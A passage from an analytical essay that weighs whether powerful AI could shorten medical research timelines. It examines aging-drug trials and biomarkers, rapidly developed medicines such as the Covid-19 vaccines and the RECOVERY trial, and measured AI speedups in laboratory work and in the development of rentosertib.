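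Meanwhile, the case for metformin has weakened. Besides the failure in mice, it had disappointing results in the Diabetes Prevention Program, an American trial that gave people at high risk of diabetes metformin, a placebo or coaching on diet and exercise. Two decades later, researchers compared how many chronic illnesses 1,173 of the participants had developed. Live Well News' *Lifestyle cut chronic disease. Metformin did not* (2026) reports that the metformin group did no better than the placebo group. This result isn't decisive, because some people in the placebo group probably took metformin later, after developing diabetes. But Austad and colleagues think that scientists choosing a drug today might well prefer another one. When a trial takes ten years to fund and six to run, few people may still be interested in the result by the time it arrives.

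A newer trial, VITAL-H, avoids the long wait by measuring health instead of lifespan. It will give 726 adults in their 60s rapamycin, the weight-loss drug semaglutide, the diabetes drug dapagliflozin or a placebo for three years. ARPA-H, a US government agency for ambitious medical research, is paying up to $38 million. Texas Public Radio's *San Antonio's Barshop Institute to test three approved drugs for slowing aging* (2026) explains that a true lifespan study would take decades, so the researchers will measure biological markers and "intrinsic capacity", a World Health Organization framework that covers mobility, thinking, senses and vitality. With about 180 people in each group, only a handful per group would die within three years, far too few to compare death rates. A good result would therefore show that people had stayed fitter, but not whether they would live longer.

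### What regulators accept

The FDA has never approved a drug to slow human aging and does not treat aging as a disease, so a company cannot simply apply to sell one. But in 2015 the agency agreed with Barzilai's group that delaying any of several illnesses of old age could be the endpoint for the TAME trial. Barzilai hopes that a successful trial would set a precedent for other drugs. Transposon Therapeutics (2026), which has an ARPA-H award of up to $22 million to test a drug for healthy aging, notes that no approved therapy extends the healthy part of life.

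For people, the nearest equivalent of the dogs' conditional approval is accelerated approval, which requires a serious condition and a surrogate endpoint reasonably likely to predict a real benefit. So far, aging is not accepted as a condition and has no accepted surrogate endpoint.

Millions of people could nevertheless, in principle, be taking a drug against aging years before anybody knew whether it was effective, useless or harmful. Rapamycin, metformin and canagliflozin are already on sale for other purposes, and in the United States a doctor may prescribe an approved drug for any use. Austad and colleagues note that demand for rapamycin is already growing.

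### How an aging clock works

A reliable biomarker of aging would remove much of this delay. Amodei guesses that such biomarkers may be what the field needs most, because they would let researchers run many quick rounds of experiments.

The best-known candidates are epigenetic clocks. Cells attach small chemical tags, called methyl groups, to their DNA, and the pattern of tags changes with age. To build a clock, researchers collect blood or tissue from thousands of people of known age and measure the share of DNA copies that carry a tag at each of many sites. A computer then finds the weights that best reproduce the people's ages. In simplified form:

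Estimated age = b₀ + b₁m₁ + b₂m₂ + … + bₙmₙ

Here m₁ to mₙ are the shares at each site, between 0 and 1, and the b's are the weights. In 2013 the biologist Steve Horvath published a clock with 353 sites whose estimates were typically within about four years of the true age.

A clock that predicted age perfectly would be useless, because it would give every 70-year-old a reading of 70. The reading helps only if people who score higher than their age fall ill sooner. Later clocks are therefore trained to predict other things, such as the time until death. DunedinPACE was trained on how fast about a thousand New Zealanders, all born in 1972 or 1973, declined over two decades in measures such as lung function and blood pressure.

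Researchers can validate an aging clock at three levels, each harder than the one before. They can check that it estimates age correctly in new people, and that it predicts from stored blood which people of the same age will die first. Both checks take days if the samples exist, and several clocks pass them. The third check is whether a treatment that lowers the clock's reading also lengthens life. Only this check would justify using the clock in place of a long trial, but it needs at least one treatment known to slow human aging, and no such treatment is known yet.

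Without that check, a clock can mislead in several ways. A drug might change a clock's reading without slowing aging, just as dyeing gray hair makes nobody younger. A blood sample also contains many types of cell, and a change in their proportions can alter the reading. If a clock reads 50 in one type and 70 in another, a sample with equal amounts of both averages 60. A drug that raises the share of the first type to 75% lowers the average to 55, although no cell has become younger. Different clocks can also give different results. In an American trial of about 220 people, two years of eating less lowered DunedinPACE readings by 2% to 3% but did not change those of two other leading clocks.

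A very capable AI could make this problem worse. Amodei asks for biomarkers that are "non-Goodhart-able", after Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good one once people aim at it. An AI might search a million molecules for the one that lowers a clock's reading the most. Each molecule's apparent effect is its true effect on aging plus the clock's error. If the two vary equally across molecules, half of the chosen molecule's apparent benefit will, on average, be error.

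Researchers therefore need long trials to validate the biomarkers that are meant to replace such trials. Only the first few have to be long, as with LDL cholesterol, and they would be much shorter if the first treatment to succeed were a rejuvenating one. If a drug cut deaths within 13 months, researchers could check every aging clock against it in that time. But a clock that worked for this drug might still fail for one that acted differently, just as steadier heartbeats did not predict survival on the heart-rhythm drugs.

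### A speedometer for aging

Austad and colleagues reject aging clocks as a basis for drug trials and propose "aging rate indicators" instead. They compare an ordinary biomarker of aging to a car's odometer, which shows how far the car has gone. Working out the speed from an odometer requires two readings with a wait in between. An aging rate indicator would show how fast someone is aging from a single reading, as a speedometer shows a car's speed.

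Researchers looked for traits that differ between normal mice and all long-lived mice, whether a drug, a diet or a mutation had lengthened their lives. They list twelve candidates, including a protein in fat that turns energy into heat and two proteins that protect brain cells. Most of the measurements came from mice that had received a drug or a restricted diet for eight months, with 10 to 20 animals of each sex per group. If these traits prove to be reliable indicators of longer life, researchers could screen drugs about four times faster than with lifespan studies, at about a twentieth of the cost.

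Researchers trained a machine-learning model on the levels of 1,051 substances in the blood of male mice. The training data came from untreated mice and mice given four life-lengthening treatments, and the researchers tested the model on a fifth treatment it had not seen. They repeated this with each of the five treatments left out in turn, and the model predicted longer life every time. But when they applied such models to females, the models also predicted longer life for two drugs that lengthen only males' lives. Austad and colleagues take this to mean that the sexes share some of the chemical changes, but a screening test based on these predictions would have approved two drugs that don't work in females. They also say it is unclear whether the method can identify drugs that fail, which is most of what a screening test has to do.

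Almost all this work comes from one group of laboratories and one stock of mice. To find similar indicators in people, Austad and colleagues suggest taking blood from several hundred healthy adults aged 55 or 60, taking it again ten years later, and looking for substances in the first sample that predicted how fast each person aged. An AI could skip most of that decade if a blood bank already held suitable pairs of samples. Like the UK Biobank samples, though, these would be limited because the donors never took the drug.

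### Would general AI soon end aging?

Amodei expects five to ten years of work by powerful AI to double the human lifespan to about 150, among other results. PYMNTS's *Anthropic CEO Sees AI-Powered Advances Doubling Human Lifespans* reports that he repeated this at Davos in January 2025, reasoning that if the doubling would otherwise take a century, AI might achieve it in five to ten years. Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, told *60 Minutes* in April 2025 that AI might help cure all disease within about a decade. The two claims differ more than they seem to, because curing even a major disease may add little to lifespan. Austad and colleagues cite estimates that eliminating every cancer after the age of 50 would raise the median lifespan by only 2% to 3%, because people saved from one disease of old age soon get another.

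Amodei gives three reasons to expect the human lifespan to double. Life expectancy almost doubled in the 20th century, from about 40 to 75, so a second doubling would continue the trend. Some drugs already raise the maximum lifespan of rats by 25% to 50%. And some turtles live 200 years, so it is possible in principle for an animal to live that long. The trend is the weakest reason because, as he acknowledges, most of the earlier gain came from preventing deaths in childhood. The best result of the mouse program, a 29% rise in median lifespan, matches only the lower part of his range for rats. The turtles don't show that humans could live as long. His forecast could still be right, but these reasons give little support for expecting a doubling within any particular decade.

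He adds in a footnote that even if AI doubled the human lifespan within five to ten years, people might not know it yet. This point matters more for the length of the delay than the forecast itself.

Derya Unutmaz, an immunologist who studies aging and has worked with OpenAI, predicted in an interview for FoundMyFitness' *Why AI Could Add Decades to Your Lifespan* that medicine would completely reverse aging within 15 years, or 20 at most. He agrees that nobody can wait 50 years to see whether a drug lets people reach 150, and suggests two ways to avoid the wait. One is the "digital twin", a computer model of a patient detailed enough to predict a drug's effects, which he thinks could cut trials to months or even weeks. The other is to measure how well the body works. If an old person suddenly had the aerobic capacity of a 20-year-old or the muscles of a 30-year-old, he says, that would be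 proof, visible within weeks.

His second point is a good one for rejuvenation, where a large, broad improvement would be hard to explain any other way, but it is weaker for any single measure. The hormone erythropoietin quickly raises aerobic capacity, which is why cyclists have abused it, yet a related drug nearly doubled the rate of strokes in a large trial in patients with diabetes and kidney disease. The digital twin faces the same obstacle as the virtual cell, on a larger scale, because training a model to predict a drug's effects over ten years requires data from people who took drugs for that long. FoundMyFitness itself cautions that no validated twin of this kind exists for consumers and that simulated results would still need testing in people.

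The psychologist Geoffrey Miller disputes such predictions in *Artificial Superintelligence is not going to magically cure all diseases*. He argues that AI companies could train language models on billions of examples of text and images, but no comparable collection exists for the chemistry of human bodies, and privacy law and ethics would make one hard to assemble. He adds that people can judge a paragraph in seconds, while a treatment's effects on the body may take decades to appear. He would rather spend the money directly on aging research, which he thinks would increase its funding at least a hundredfold.

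Some readers disagreed with Miller in the comments. One proposed that a superintelligence could run trillions of experiments on tissue in tiny devices, test treatments on short-lived animals and donated bodies, and perhaps simulate the body from its atoms up. Miller answered that biology has no basic laws suited to such a simulation, and that microscopic robots for removing cancer cells would probably kill the first several thousand patients. Another reader accepted that slow experiments might be necessary but still expected success within a decade, and doubted that China would share Miller's scruples about collecting data. A third agreed with Miller and thought people were treating a cure for aging as only a little harder than a mathematics competition.

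Miller's argument about data is weaker than he thinks. The Interventions Testing Program fed rapamycin to mice, counted deaths, and found that the drug lengthens life, all without a detailed model of a mouse. Trial and error can work where data is scarce, and an AI could improve it by choosing better candidates than people do. That shouldn't be hard, since fewer than 20% of the experts' suggestions succeed, although Austad and colleagues see no evidence yet that language models do better. Miller's argument about feedback is much stronger, because each round of trial and error has to wait for a trial to finish. The replies mostly describe ways to find better candidates by getting more data from tissue and small animals. They don't explain how anyone could learn what a candidate does to a person over twenty years in less time than that.

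### Living until the next treatment

Some optimists answer that people don't need a finished cure if medical progress adds more than a year to their remaining life expectancy for every year that passes. The theorist Aubrey de Grey coined the phrase "longevity escape velocity" for this point in 2004, according to The New Yorker's *How to Live Forever and Get Rich Doing It* (2025). Unutmaz expects to reach it within eight to ten years. Amodei thinks it might follow once lifespans reach 150, but says it may not be biologically possible.

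A treatment that makes 70-year-olds biologically eight years younger halves their risk of dying, but they go on aging, and at 78 their risk is back to 2% a year. If a new treatment then takes off another eight years, and others follow every eight years, their risk never rises above 2%. They would live an average of at least about 50 more years, even though no single treatment was a cure. Each new treatment would have to repair the damage that earlier ones had left.

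Early treatments would be valuable even if escape velocity never came. On the same figures, a 70-year-old has about a 54% chance of living another 15 years, by which time Unutmaz expects medicine to reverse aging. Halving mortality now would raise that chance to about 73%. This is a reason to test modest drugs such as rapamycin soon instead of waiting for general AI to find better ones.

The argument also makes testing easier, because it does not require proof that anyone will reach 150. Each treatment needs only to cut deaths over the next few years, and a trial of a strongly rejuvenating one could show that in little more than a year. But new treatments must keep arriving on time, and doctors may not know what the later ones have to repair until the damage appears. The oldest person on record, Jeanne Calment, died at 122. If a new kind of damage becomes fatal at 130, doctors may first learn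 of it when the earliest treated patients reach that age. A 70-year-old who began treatment tomorrow would turn 130 in 60 years.

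## Medicines that were developed unusually fast

A few medicines have reached patients within months instead of the usual decade. Their timelines show which delays people removed when they were in a hurry and which remained.

### The Covid-19 vaccines

The best-known examples are the two mRNA vaccines against Covid-19, one from Moderna and one from Pfizer and BioNTech. An mRNA vaccine carries genetic instructions that cause the body's cells to make a piece of the virus, in this case the spike protein on its surface, which the immune system learns to recognize. Vaccines normally take more than ten years to develop, and early in the pandemic most realistic estimates for a Covid-19 vaccine were 18 months, according to *Exploring the acceptability of controlled human infection with SARSCoV2*. Moderna developed its vaccine in just over eleven months.

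| Date in 2020 | Days since publication of the sequence | Step |
| --- | --- | --- |
| January 11 | 0 | Chinese scientists publish the virus's genetic sequence |
| January 13 | 2 | Moderna and the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) settle the design |
| February 7 | 27 | Moderna finishes the first batch for human use |
| March 16 | 65 | The first volunteer gets an injection (Phase 1) |
| May 29 | 139 | Phase 2 starts |
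| July 27 | 198 | Phase 3 starts |
| November 16 | 310 | Moderna announces the first Phase 3 result |
| December 18 | 342 | The FDA authorizes emergency use |

Pfizer and BioNTech started Phase 3 on the same day as Moderna, announced their first result a week earlier and got FDA authorization on December 11.

The design took two days, so an AI that produced it instantly would have shortened the 342 days by two. It was quick because the slow research was already done. Scientists had injected mRNA into mice in 1990 and tested it as a vaccine in animals in 1993, according to *RNA therapy*. Before the pandemic, companies had also tested mRNA vaccines in people against two strains of bird flu and the Zika virus, as *Development of mRNA Vaccines* describes. Researchers studying MERS, a related coronavirus, had found two small changes that hold the spike protein in the right shape. If the new virus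 had belonged to an unfamiliar family, the design might have taken years.

Moderna saved much of the rest of the time by overlapping steps. It tested the vaccine in animals while producing the first batches for people, according to *Progress and Prospects on Vaccine Development against SARS-CoV-2*. It also started Phase 2 before Phase 1 ended, and Phase 3 before Phase 2 ended. The US government took on most of the financial risk of this overlap. It committed about $2.5 billion to Moderna for development and the first 100 million doses, so Moderna could manufacture on a large scale before it knew whether the vaccine worked. Government money also helped it enroll 30,000 volunteers in three months.

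High infection rates shortened Moderna's Phase 3 trial, which compared how many vaccinated and unvaccinated volunteers caught Covid-19. New cases reported each day in the United States nearly quadrupled between mid-September and mid-November. The first analysis covered 95 cases among the volunteers, 90 of them in the placebo group. If the infection rate had been a tenth as high, Moderna would have needed ten times as many volunteers or a much longer trial.

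But the trial still had to wait for volunteers to develop immunity. They got their second dose 28 days after the first, and Moderna counted only cases that began at least 14 days after that, so no infection before September 7 could count toward the main result. The gap between doses was partly a choice, since Johnson & Johnson tested a single-dose vaccine, but any vaccine needs a week or two to produce immunity. The FDA also wanted half the volunteers to have at least two months of safety monitoring after their last dose, and Moderna reached that point only in late November. Even if the trial had shown sooner that the vaccine worked, authorization would not have come earlier unless the FDA had relaxed this rule.

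### Could two months have been enough?

Amodei writes that the mRNA vaccines took nine months to approve and "arguably should have been approved in ~2 months". He doesn't explain the two-month figure. His nine-month figure fits the dates only if he counts from the first injection in March, because eleven months passed between the sequence and the authorization. Approval within two months of the sequence would have required a faster start, since the first volunteer got an injection 65 days after the sequence.

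Two months from the first injection is more plausible, but it would have required a human challenge trial, in which researchers deliberately infect volunteers instead of waiting for them to catch the disease. Researchers have tested vaccines against cholera, malaria and typhoid this way, according to *The Emergency Response Capacity of Plant-Based Biopharmaceutical Manufacturing*. In March 2020 Nir Eyal, Marc Lipsitch and Peter Smith proposed such trials for Covid-19 in *Human Challenge Studies to Accelerate Coronavirus Vaccine Licensure*. They argued that every week of delay would lead to many thousands of deaths, and that competent adults could consent to the risk.

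A challenge trial needs very few people. Suppose researchers vaccinate 20 volunteers, give 20 others a placebo and expose all of them to the virus. If half of the placebo group and only one vaccinated volunteer become infected, the difference is very unlikely to be due to chance. The trial takes eight weeks, with 42 days for both doses to take effect and 14 days to watch for infection. If Moderna's first volunteers had all started on March 16 and later agreed to be exposed, the result could have come on May 11, four months after the virus's genetic sequence was published.

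This schedule assumes that a safe, standardized dose of the virus was ready by the end of April. When Britain ran a Covid-19 challenge study, without a vaccine, the first volunteer received the virus in March 2021, about four and a half months after the government announced the funding. The researchers first had to produce the virus to medical standards and get ethical approval. Of the 34 volunteers in the main analysis, 18 became infected and none became seriously ill. If British researchers had started these preparations the day the sequence was published, they could have exposed vaccinated volunteers in late May 2020 and had an answer around June 10. A three-week review, like the FDA's review of Pfizer's vaccine, would have led to authorization around July 1, nearly six months after the sequence was published and more than five months sooner than in reality.

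There were serious objections to deliberately infecting volunteers. In spring 2020 doctors had no treatment known to save a volunteer who became severely ill. For safety, researchers would have infected only healthy young adults, so the trial would have shown little about protection for the old, who were most likely to die. It would also have been too small to reveal uncommon side effects. The large Phase 3 trials also missed one such effect, so it does not count in favor of the slower schedule. In 2021 doctors learned that the mRNA vaccines cause heart inflammation in roughly one in 10,000 to 25,000 young men after the second dose.

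Authorities could also have authorized the vaccine once it raised volunteers' antibodies, but nobody yet knew what level was protective. An mRNA vaccine from the German company CureVac also produced antibodies in early trials, but in a large trial in 2021 it prevented only 48% of cases.

The supply of doses would have limited how many people an earlier authorization could help. In November 2020 Pfizer expected to produce up to 50 million doses by the end of the year, half its earlier target and enough for 25 million people. Amodei is right that months of the delay were avoidable, but finishing in two months would have required preparations that nobody had made, and most people would still have had to wait for factories to produce their doses.

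### An old steroid in a new trial

By the time Moderna started Phase 3, British researchers had found that dexamethasone, a cheap steroid that calms the immune system, reduced deaths from Covid-19. Their trial, RECOVERY, tested several existing drugs at once in hospital patients. According to *Experiences of the Data Monitoring Committee for the RECOVERY trial* (Sandercock, Darbyshire and colleagues, 2022), the researchers started writing the plan on March 9, 2020, submitted it for approval on March 13 and enrolled the first patient on March 19. This start-up work normally takes companies more than seven months.

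For the dexamethasone comparison, a computer randomly assigned 2,104 patients to get the drug for up to ten days and 4,321 to get only the usual care. The endpoint was death within 28 days. Horby, Lim and colleagues (2021) report these final results:

| Patients' condition at the start | Deaths with dexamethasone | Deaths with usual care |
| --- | --- | --- |
| On a ventilator | 29.3% | 41.4% |
| On oxygen only | 23.3% | 26.2% |
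| Neither | 17.8% | 14.0% |
| All patients | 22.9% | 25.7% |

The University of Oxford's *Low-cost dexamethasone reduces death by up to one third in hospitalised patients* (2020) announced the trial's first results on June 16, 89 days after the first patient joined and 99 days after the researchers started planning it. Dexamethasone helped patients who needed a ventilator or oxygen. It may have harmed the others, though that difference could be due to chance.

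Dexamethasone's trial was quick even though the drug's effect was moderate. It reduced the overall death rate by about a sixth (an age-adjusted rate ratio of 0.83). By the event formula, adjusted for the larger control group, a trial needs about 1,000 deaths to detect an effect of that size. RECOVERY recorded 1,592 deaths because the disease killed about a quarter of the patients within a month and enrollment passed 400 patients a day in April. At 200 patients a month, enrollment for the dexamethasone comparison would have taken 32 months.

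The researchers enrolled patients this quickly by asking very little of the hospitals. Staff filled in one online form for each patient who went home, died or reached 28 days, and national health records supplied much of the remaining data. The design drew heavily on ISIS-2, a very large and simple trial of heart attack treatments in the 1980s, according to *Large simple randomized controlled trials*. Doctors had used dexamethasone since the 1960s and knew its side effects, so the researchers could skip the early trial phases.

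After sixty years of using the drug, doctors still didn't know whether to give it to Covid-19 patients. Horby and colleagues note that many treatment guidelines advised against steroids, while Chinese doctors recommended them for severe cases. A very good reasoner might have guessed that the drug would help the sickest patients, whose own immune systems were damaging their lungs. But suppressing the immune system might also have helped the virus, and only a trial could show which effect was larger.

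RECOVERY could have been faster still. It enrolled only about 15% of Britain's hospitalized Covid-19 patients, and the share at individual hospitals ranged from 3% to 80%. In *Effects of rapid recruitment and dissemination on Covid-19 mortality*, Knowlson and Torgerson (2020) calculate that if 50% had enrolled, the trial could have finished recruiting by April 1, reported on April 9 and saved about 2,880 more lives by mid-July. April 9 is too early, because the first patient did not complete 28 days of follow-up until April 16. Patients who joined on April 1 completed theirs on April 29, so with eight days for analysis the result would have come around May 7. That is still almost six weeks sooner than the actual result, but it would have saved fewer than 2,880 additional lives, because many of the patients counted in that estimate entered the hospital in April.

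The researchers saved a month by announcing the result before a journal published it. Knowlson and Torgerson estimate that this saved more than 200 lives in Britain alone.

### A gene editor for one baby

KJ Muldoon, born in August 2024, had CPS1 deficiency, a genetic disease that affects about one person in 1.3 million. His liver could not make an enzyme that helps remove ammonia, a waste product from the breakdown of protein. Without treatment, ammonia builds up within days of birth and damages the brain. About half of babies with this early-onset form die in infancy, according to *In Vivo Base Editing for Neonatal Inborn Errors of Metabolism*.

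His doctors in Philadelphia commissioned a treatment for his mutation, a single wrong letter in the DNA. The treatment combined a base editor, which changes one DNA letter into another, with a guide molecule that directs the editor to the right place. Tiny fat droplets carried the instructions for both into his liver cells. He received the first infusion about seven months after his diagnosis, according to *Advances in CRISPR Base Editing*. In that time, the team tested the treatment in cells with KJ's mutation, in mice to check that it worked, and in monkeys to look for harmful effects. It corrected 42% of liver cells in the mice, according to Fierce Biotech's *FDA illuminates new approval pathway for bespoke gene editing therapies*. The FDA took only a week to approve the doctors' application to treat this one patient.

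KJ received a low dose at about seven months old and a dose three times as large a month later. He could then eat more protein and needed only half as much of the medicine that controls his ammonia. He also had several viral infections without the dangerous rise in ammonia that such illnesses can cause. Some liver measurements rose temporarily, but he had no serious side effects.

This is good evidence of a benefit, though it comes from one child with no comparison group. The doctors did not take a sample of his liver, which would have been risky, so they could not directly measure how many cells the treatment corrected. He still needed medicine and a restricted diet. Some benefits were visible within weeks because ammonia responds quickly to food and infection. It will take years to learn whether the correction lasts and whether the editor made harmful changes elsewhere in his DNA.

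Like the vaccine, KJ's treatment depended on slow earlier work. Chemists built the first base editors in 2016 and 2017, and his doctors had been preparing since 2023 to make treatments for individual patients. In *Making the impossible possible*, Almendro and Kassim (2025) describe a decade of progress from early laboratory experiments to this case. Both work for Danaher, whose companies manufactured parts of the treatment.

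Developers could use the same method to correct many other mutations by changing little more than the guide molecule. But if each new version needed its own full set of trials, nobody could afford to develop treatments for mutations that affect only a handful of people. In February 2026 the FDA published a draft policy called the plausible mechanism framework. A developer would have to identify the genetic cause of a disease, show that the treatment corrects it, and show that treated patients do better than untreated patients did in the past. The FDA could then approve the treatment based on a small trial without a control group. According to Fierce Biotech, the FDA would keep collecting data and could withdraw a treatment that proved unsafe or ineffective.

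The policy would also let developers add versions for mutations that no patient in the trial had. A second draft, FDA's *Individualized Human Genome Editing Products* (2026), came out on October 27 and describes how one license could cover many versions. BioSpace's *Plug-and-play gene therapy* explains that the developer would define in advance which parts may vary and within what limits. Analysts at BMO Capital Markets expect that later versions could then rely mainly on laboratory evidence, which would remove whole rounds of human testing.

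The October draft isn't binding, and the FDA is taking comments on it until November 27. The February framework was also still a draft in July, according to Life Science Leader's *Understanding FDA's Plausible Mechanism Framework For Genetic Medicines* (2026). The officials who introduced that framework have since left the agency, though BioSpace reports that their successors support the approach. The approach suits diseases with one known genetic cause, particularly in the liver, which the fat droplets reach easily. It would not help with diseases influenced by hundreds of genes, or with aging, which has no single known error to correct.

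### The attempts that failed or took longer

These three medicines are famous because they succeeded. RECOVERY tested 14 treatments in adults in its first two years, and most of them did not reduce deaths. CureVac's vaccine reached a large trial quickly but did not perform well enough to sell. Sanofi and GSK found in December 2020 that their vaccine produced a weak response in older people because the dose was too low. They had to start a new Phase 2 trial in February 2021, and European regulators did not approve the vaccine until November 2022. The dosing error helped stretch development from a possible eleven months to nearly three years. Vaccine makers have also worked on HIV since the 1980s without success, although they could design a candidate from its genetic sequence as quickly as Moderna did for Covid-19. HIV changes constantly and hides in the body's own cells, and researchers still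 don't know how to produce lasting protection.

All three successes also had endpoints that could be measured quickly: infections within weeks, deaths within 28 days, and changes in ammonia within days. *Additional consensus recommendations for conducting complex innovative trials of oncology agents* gives four reasons why the British Covid-19 trials went so fast. Huge numbers of patients suddenly became available, hospitals moved research staff to the trials, most of the drugs were already familiar, and results could be measured within 28 days. Cancer trials rarely have any of these advantages.

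General AI could make some of them more common, for instance by finding new uses for familiar drugs. Hospitals could also keep the short forms and the links to health records that RECOVERY used. But the Covid-19 trials got their extra staff partly because hospitals paused research on other diseases, and regulators put the vaccines ahead of other work. If AI produced hundreds of promising medicines at once, they could not all get priority.

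## What AI has sped up so far in laboratories and drug pipelines

None of these fast medicines owed its speed mainly to AI. But laboratories and drug companies have used AI for several years, long enough to see where it saves time. The savings are very large for some individual tasks and much smaller for whole projects.

### Fast tasks in slow projects

Hebenstreit and colleagues collected 20 acceleration factors from 16 publications and based the factors in their formula on these. Most of the 20 were either below 3 or very high (above 10 for laboratory work and above 50 for thinking work).

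The smaller speedups mostly come from people using AI as an assistant. Consultants worked 1.3 times faster with it, professional writers 1.7 times and programmers 2.2 times, although the last figure comes from GitHub, which sells the assistant the programmers used. The larger speedups come from systems that complete a task alone. One system wrote encyclopedia articles in eight minutes each, while human editors report needing 10 to 40 hours. Another took five minutes to find which genes differed in activity between samples, a job that takes specialist facilities 10 to 12 hours. But finding out what one of those genes does in a mouse may then take six months.

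Some of the high speedup factors for laboratory work measure throughput, the number of experiments a laboratory finishes per week, rather than how soon any one experiment finishes. An automated chemistry system that handled 16 samples in parallel ran 688 experiments in eight days. A chemist working by hand would need about half a day for each, or 344 days in total, so the system was roughly 40 times faster. But its 43 batches averaged about four and a half hours each, so a chemist who needed each result before planning the next experiment might have gained very little.

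A company that runs a cloud laboratory, which customers control over the internet, claims the lab produces data 90 times faster than usual, in 24 hours instead of three months. But by the company's own figures, the time to publication fell only from about two years to one. In another project, researchers used AI to engineer proteins and finished in six months, at most twice as fast as the usual six to twelve. Some of that time was spent waiting for shipments. The researchers thought better planning could cut the total to two months, and continuous operation could cut it to one or two weeks, up to 50 times faster than usual.

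Hebenstreit and colleagues use speedup factors of 100 for thinking and 25 for laboratory work in their formula. Both are below the highest values they found, and one AI system has a claimed speedup of more than 100 for complete projects done entirely on computers. But none of their examples shows a gain of that size for a whole project that includes experiments on living things.

They also asked eight senior biomedical researchers to apply the factors to projects they had led from the first idea to publication. Those projects took six years on average, and thinking work made up 73% of that time. All seven who answered about designing experiments thought a factor of 100 was too high. Seven of the eight said the same about coming up with hypotheses, and seven of the eight thought 25 was too high for running experiments. The researchers were more open to large gains in paperwork. Four of seven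 found the factor plausible for ethics approval, and four of eight found it plausible for writing the paper.

The researchers' doubts about running experiments deserve more weight than their doubts about designing them, because they know from experience how long experiments take. One had needed blood from 200 people, and another had to measure an effect three months after a treatment. Nobody has comparable experience with an AI that designs experiments better than these researchers do. The survey also covered research as scientists do it now, because the review deliberately left out the possibility that simulations might replace experiments.

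All eight considered the scientific community's ability to absorb new tools at least a moderate limit, and six called it major or crucial. This limit may matter less for general AI than for today's software, because if AI does the research itself, thousands of biologists don't have to learn a new method first. Peer review is another social delay. In one study it took 17 weeks, although a reviewer spends only about six hours on each review. AI could remove most of that wait, but this would speed up research only modestly, because scientists can already read and use a paper before a journal accepts it.

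### People and robots at the bench

The systems' developers reported most of these speed-ups, and they had no control group. Hong and colleagues included one in a randomized trial published in February 2026. They assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to attempt a series of standard biology tasks, either with access to AI chatbots or with only the internet.

Four of the 77 people with AI completed the main sequence of tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it. The AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks. The largest difference was in growing cells, where 69% succeeded with AI and 55% without, but even that could have been due to chance. Pooling the results, the researchers estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.6.

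A benefit of that size would matter, but the trial was too small to confirm it or rule it out. It also used models from mid-2025, which are now well behind the best. The result still shows that information from an AI about a procedure does not automatically give a beginner the skill to carry it out. This is one reason developers want robots to do the physical work.

In February 2026 OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks reported an experiment of this kind. OpenAI's GPT-5 designed mixtures for making a protein outside living cells, robots prepared and tested them, and GPT-5 used the results to design the next set. After six rounds and more than 36,000 mixtures, the protein cost 40% less to make than with the best published method.

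This is good evidence that AI can run a cycle of design, test and learning with little human help. It is weaker evidence about speed, since no human team had the same robots and budget for comparison. The task was also unusually well suited to automation, because the reactions take hours instead of months, thousands fit on a few hundred plates, and a machine can read the result directly. Hebenstreit and colleagues found reports that automated laboratories are harder to use for exploratory work, where researchers often change direction and have to work out remotely why something failed.

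### One drug from computer to clinic

Rentosertib is a pill for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease of unknown cause that scars the lungs until the patient can no longer breathe. Insilico Medicine used AI to choose the drug's target and design the molecule.

Insilico's software ranked proteins by combining measurements of diseased lung tissue with information about the proteins from papers, patents and grant applications. A protein called TNIK ranked first. Cancer researchers had studied TNIK for years, and others had linked it to processes that drive scarring, but nobody had developed a drug against it for this disease. A second program then proposed molecules that would fit into a pocket of the protein, whose shape laboratories had already measured. Chemists made and tested the most promising ones. The early versions bound well, but liver enzymes broke them down too quickly, so the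 molecules went through further rounds of design. Insilico had its drug candidate about 18 months after it began looking for a target.

How much time this saved depends on the comparison. Hebenstreit and colleagues use at least five to six years as the normal time, which gives a speedup of more than 3 times. Insilico's own account, *AI Meets IPF*, gives an industry average of 2.5 to 4 years from the start of a project to a candidate, which implies a speedup of about 1.7 to 2.7 times. The company also reports that its later projects took 13 months on average to reach a candidate.

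The rest of rentosertib's development looks much more ordinary. The last row applies only if the drug succeeds. It uses an estimate by Zuojun Xu, the physician leading the Phase 3 trial, reported by Insilico Medicine (2026).

| Stage | Time |
| --- | --- |
| Start of the project to candidate | about 18 months |
| Candidate to first trials in people | about 12 months |
| First trials to start of Phase 2a | about 16 months |
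| Phase 2a | 14 months |
| End of Phase 2a to first Phase 3 patient | 25 months |
| Start of Phase 3 to approval | 36 to 48 months |

The total is 10 to 11 years. If choosing the target and designing the molecule had taken 2.5 to 6 years instead of 18 months, the total would have been 1 to 4.5 years longer. So AI made this stage up to four times faster, but the whole path only about 1.1 to 1.4 times faster. If an AI had found the same molecule in an afternoon, the drug would reach patients another 18 months sooner, which is less than the gap between the Phase 2a and Phase 3 trials.

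The Phase 2a trial, a small early version of Phase 2, enrolled 71 patients at 22 hospitals in China. For 12 weeks, each patient took either a placebo or the drug at 30 milligrams once a day, 30 milligrams twice a day or 60 milligrams once a day. Doctors measured how much air the patients could force out of their lungs. This volume rose by an average of 98.4 milliliters (95% confidence interval 10.9 to 185.9) in the 18 patients who took 60 milligrams once a day, and fell by an average of 20.3 milliliters (95% confidence interval −116.1 to 75.6) in the 17 who took the placebo.

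A rise is encouraging because the existing drugs only slow the decline. But the two intervals imply a difference of about 119 milliliters, give or take about 130, so chance could still explain it. That schedule also had the best result of the three, and the best result among several small groups usually looks better than the true effect. AJMC's *AI-Derived Therapy for IPF Shows Potential in Phase 2a Trial* reports that the quality-of-life results were "largely inconclusive".

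Insilico Medicine announced on September 9, 2026 that the first Phase 3 patient had received the drug. The trial will follow 320 patients at 47 hospitals in China for 52 weeks each. In Phase 2a, each hospital enrolled about one patient every three months. At that rate, 47 hospitals would need about 19 months to enroll 320 patients, and the last patient would finish a year later. With roughly another year for analysis and regulatory review, the total matches Xu's estimate of three to four years. The 52 weeks of follow-up make up about a quarter to a third of that time, and the rest is mostly recruitment and review. Patients typically survive three to four years after diagnosis, so about half of those diagnosed at the start of the trial will die before any approval.

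Insilico also reports that rentosertib lowered patients' readings on six aging clocks. The company chose TNIK partly because it features in such clocks, so this result is weaker evidence that the drug affects aging than it may appear. It also does not show that the drug extends life.

### Do AI-discovered drugs succeed more often?

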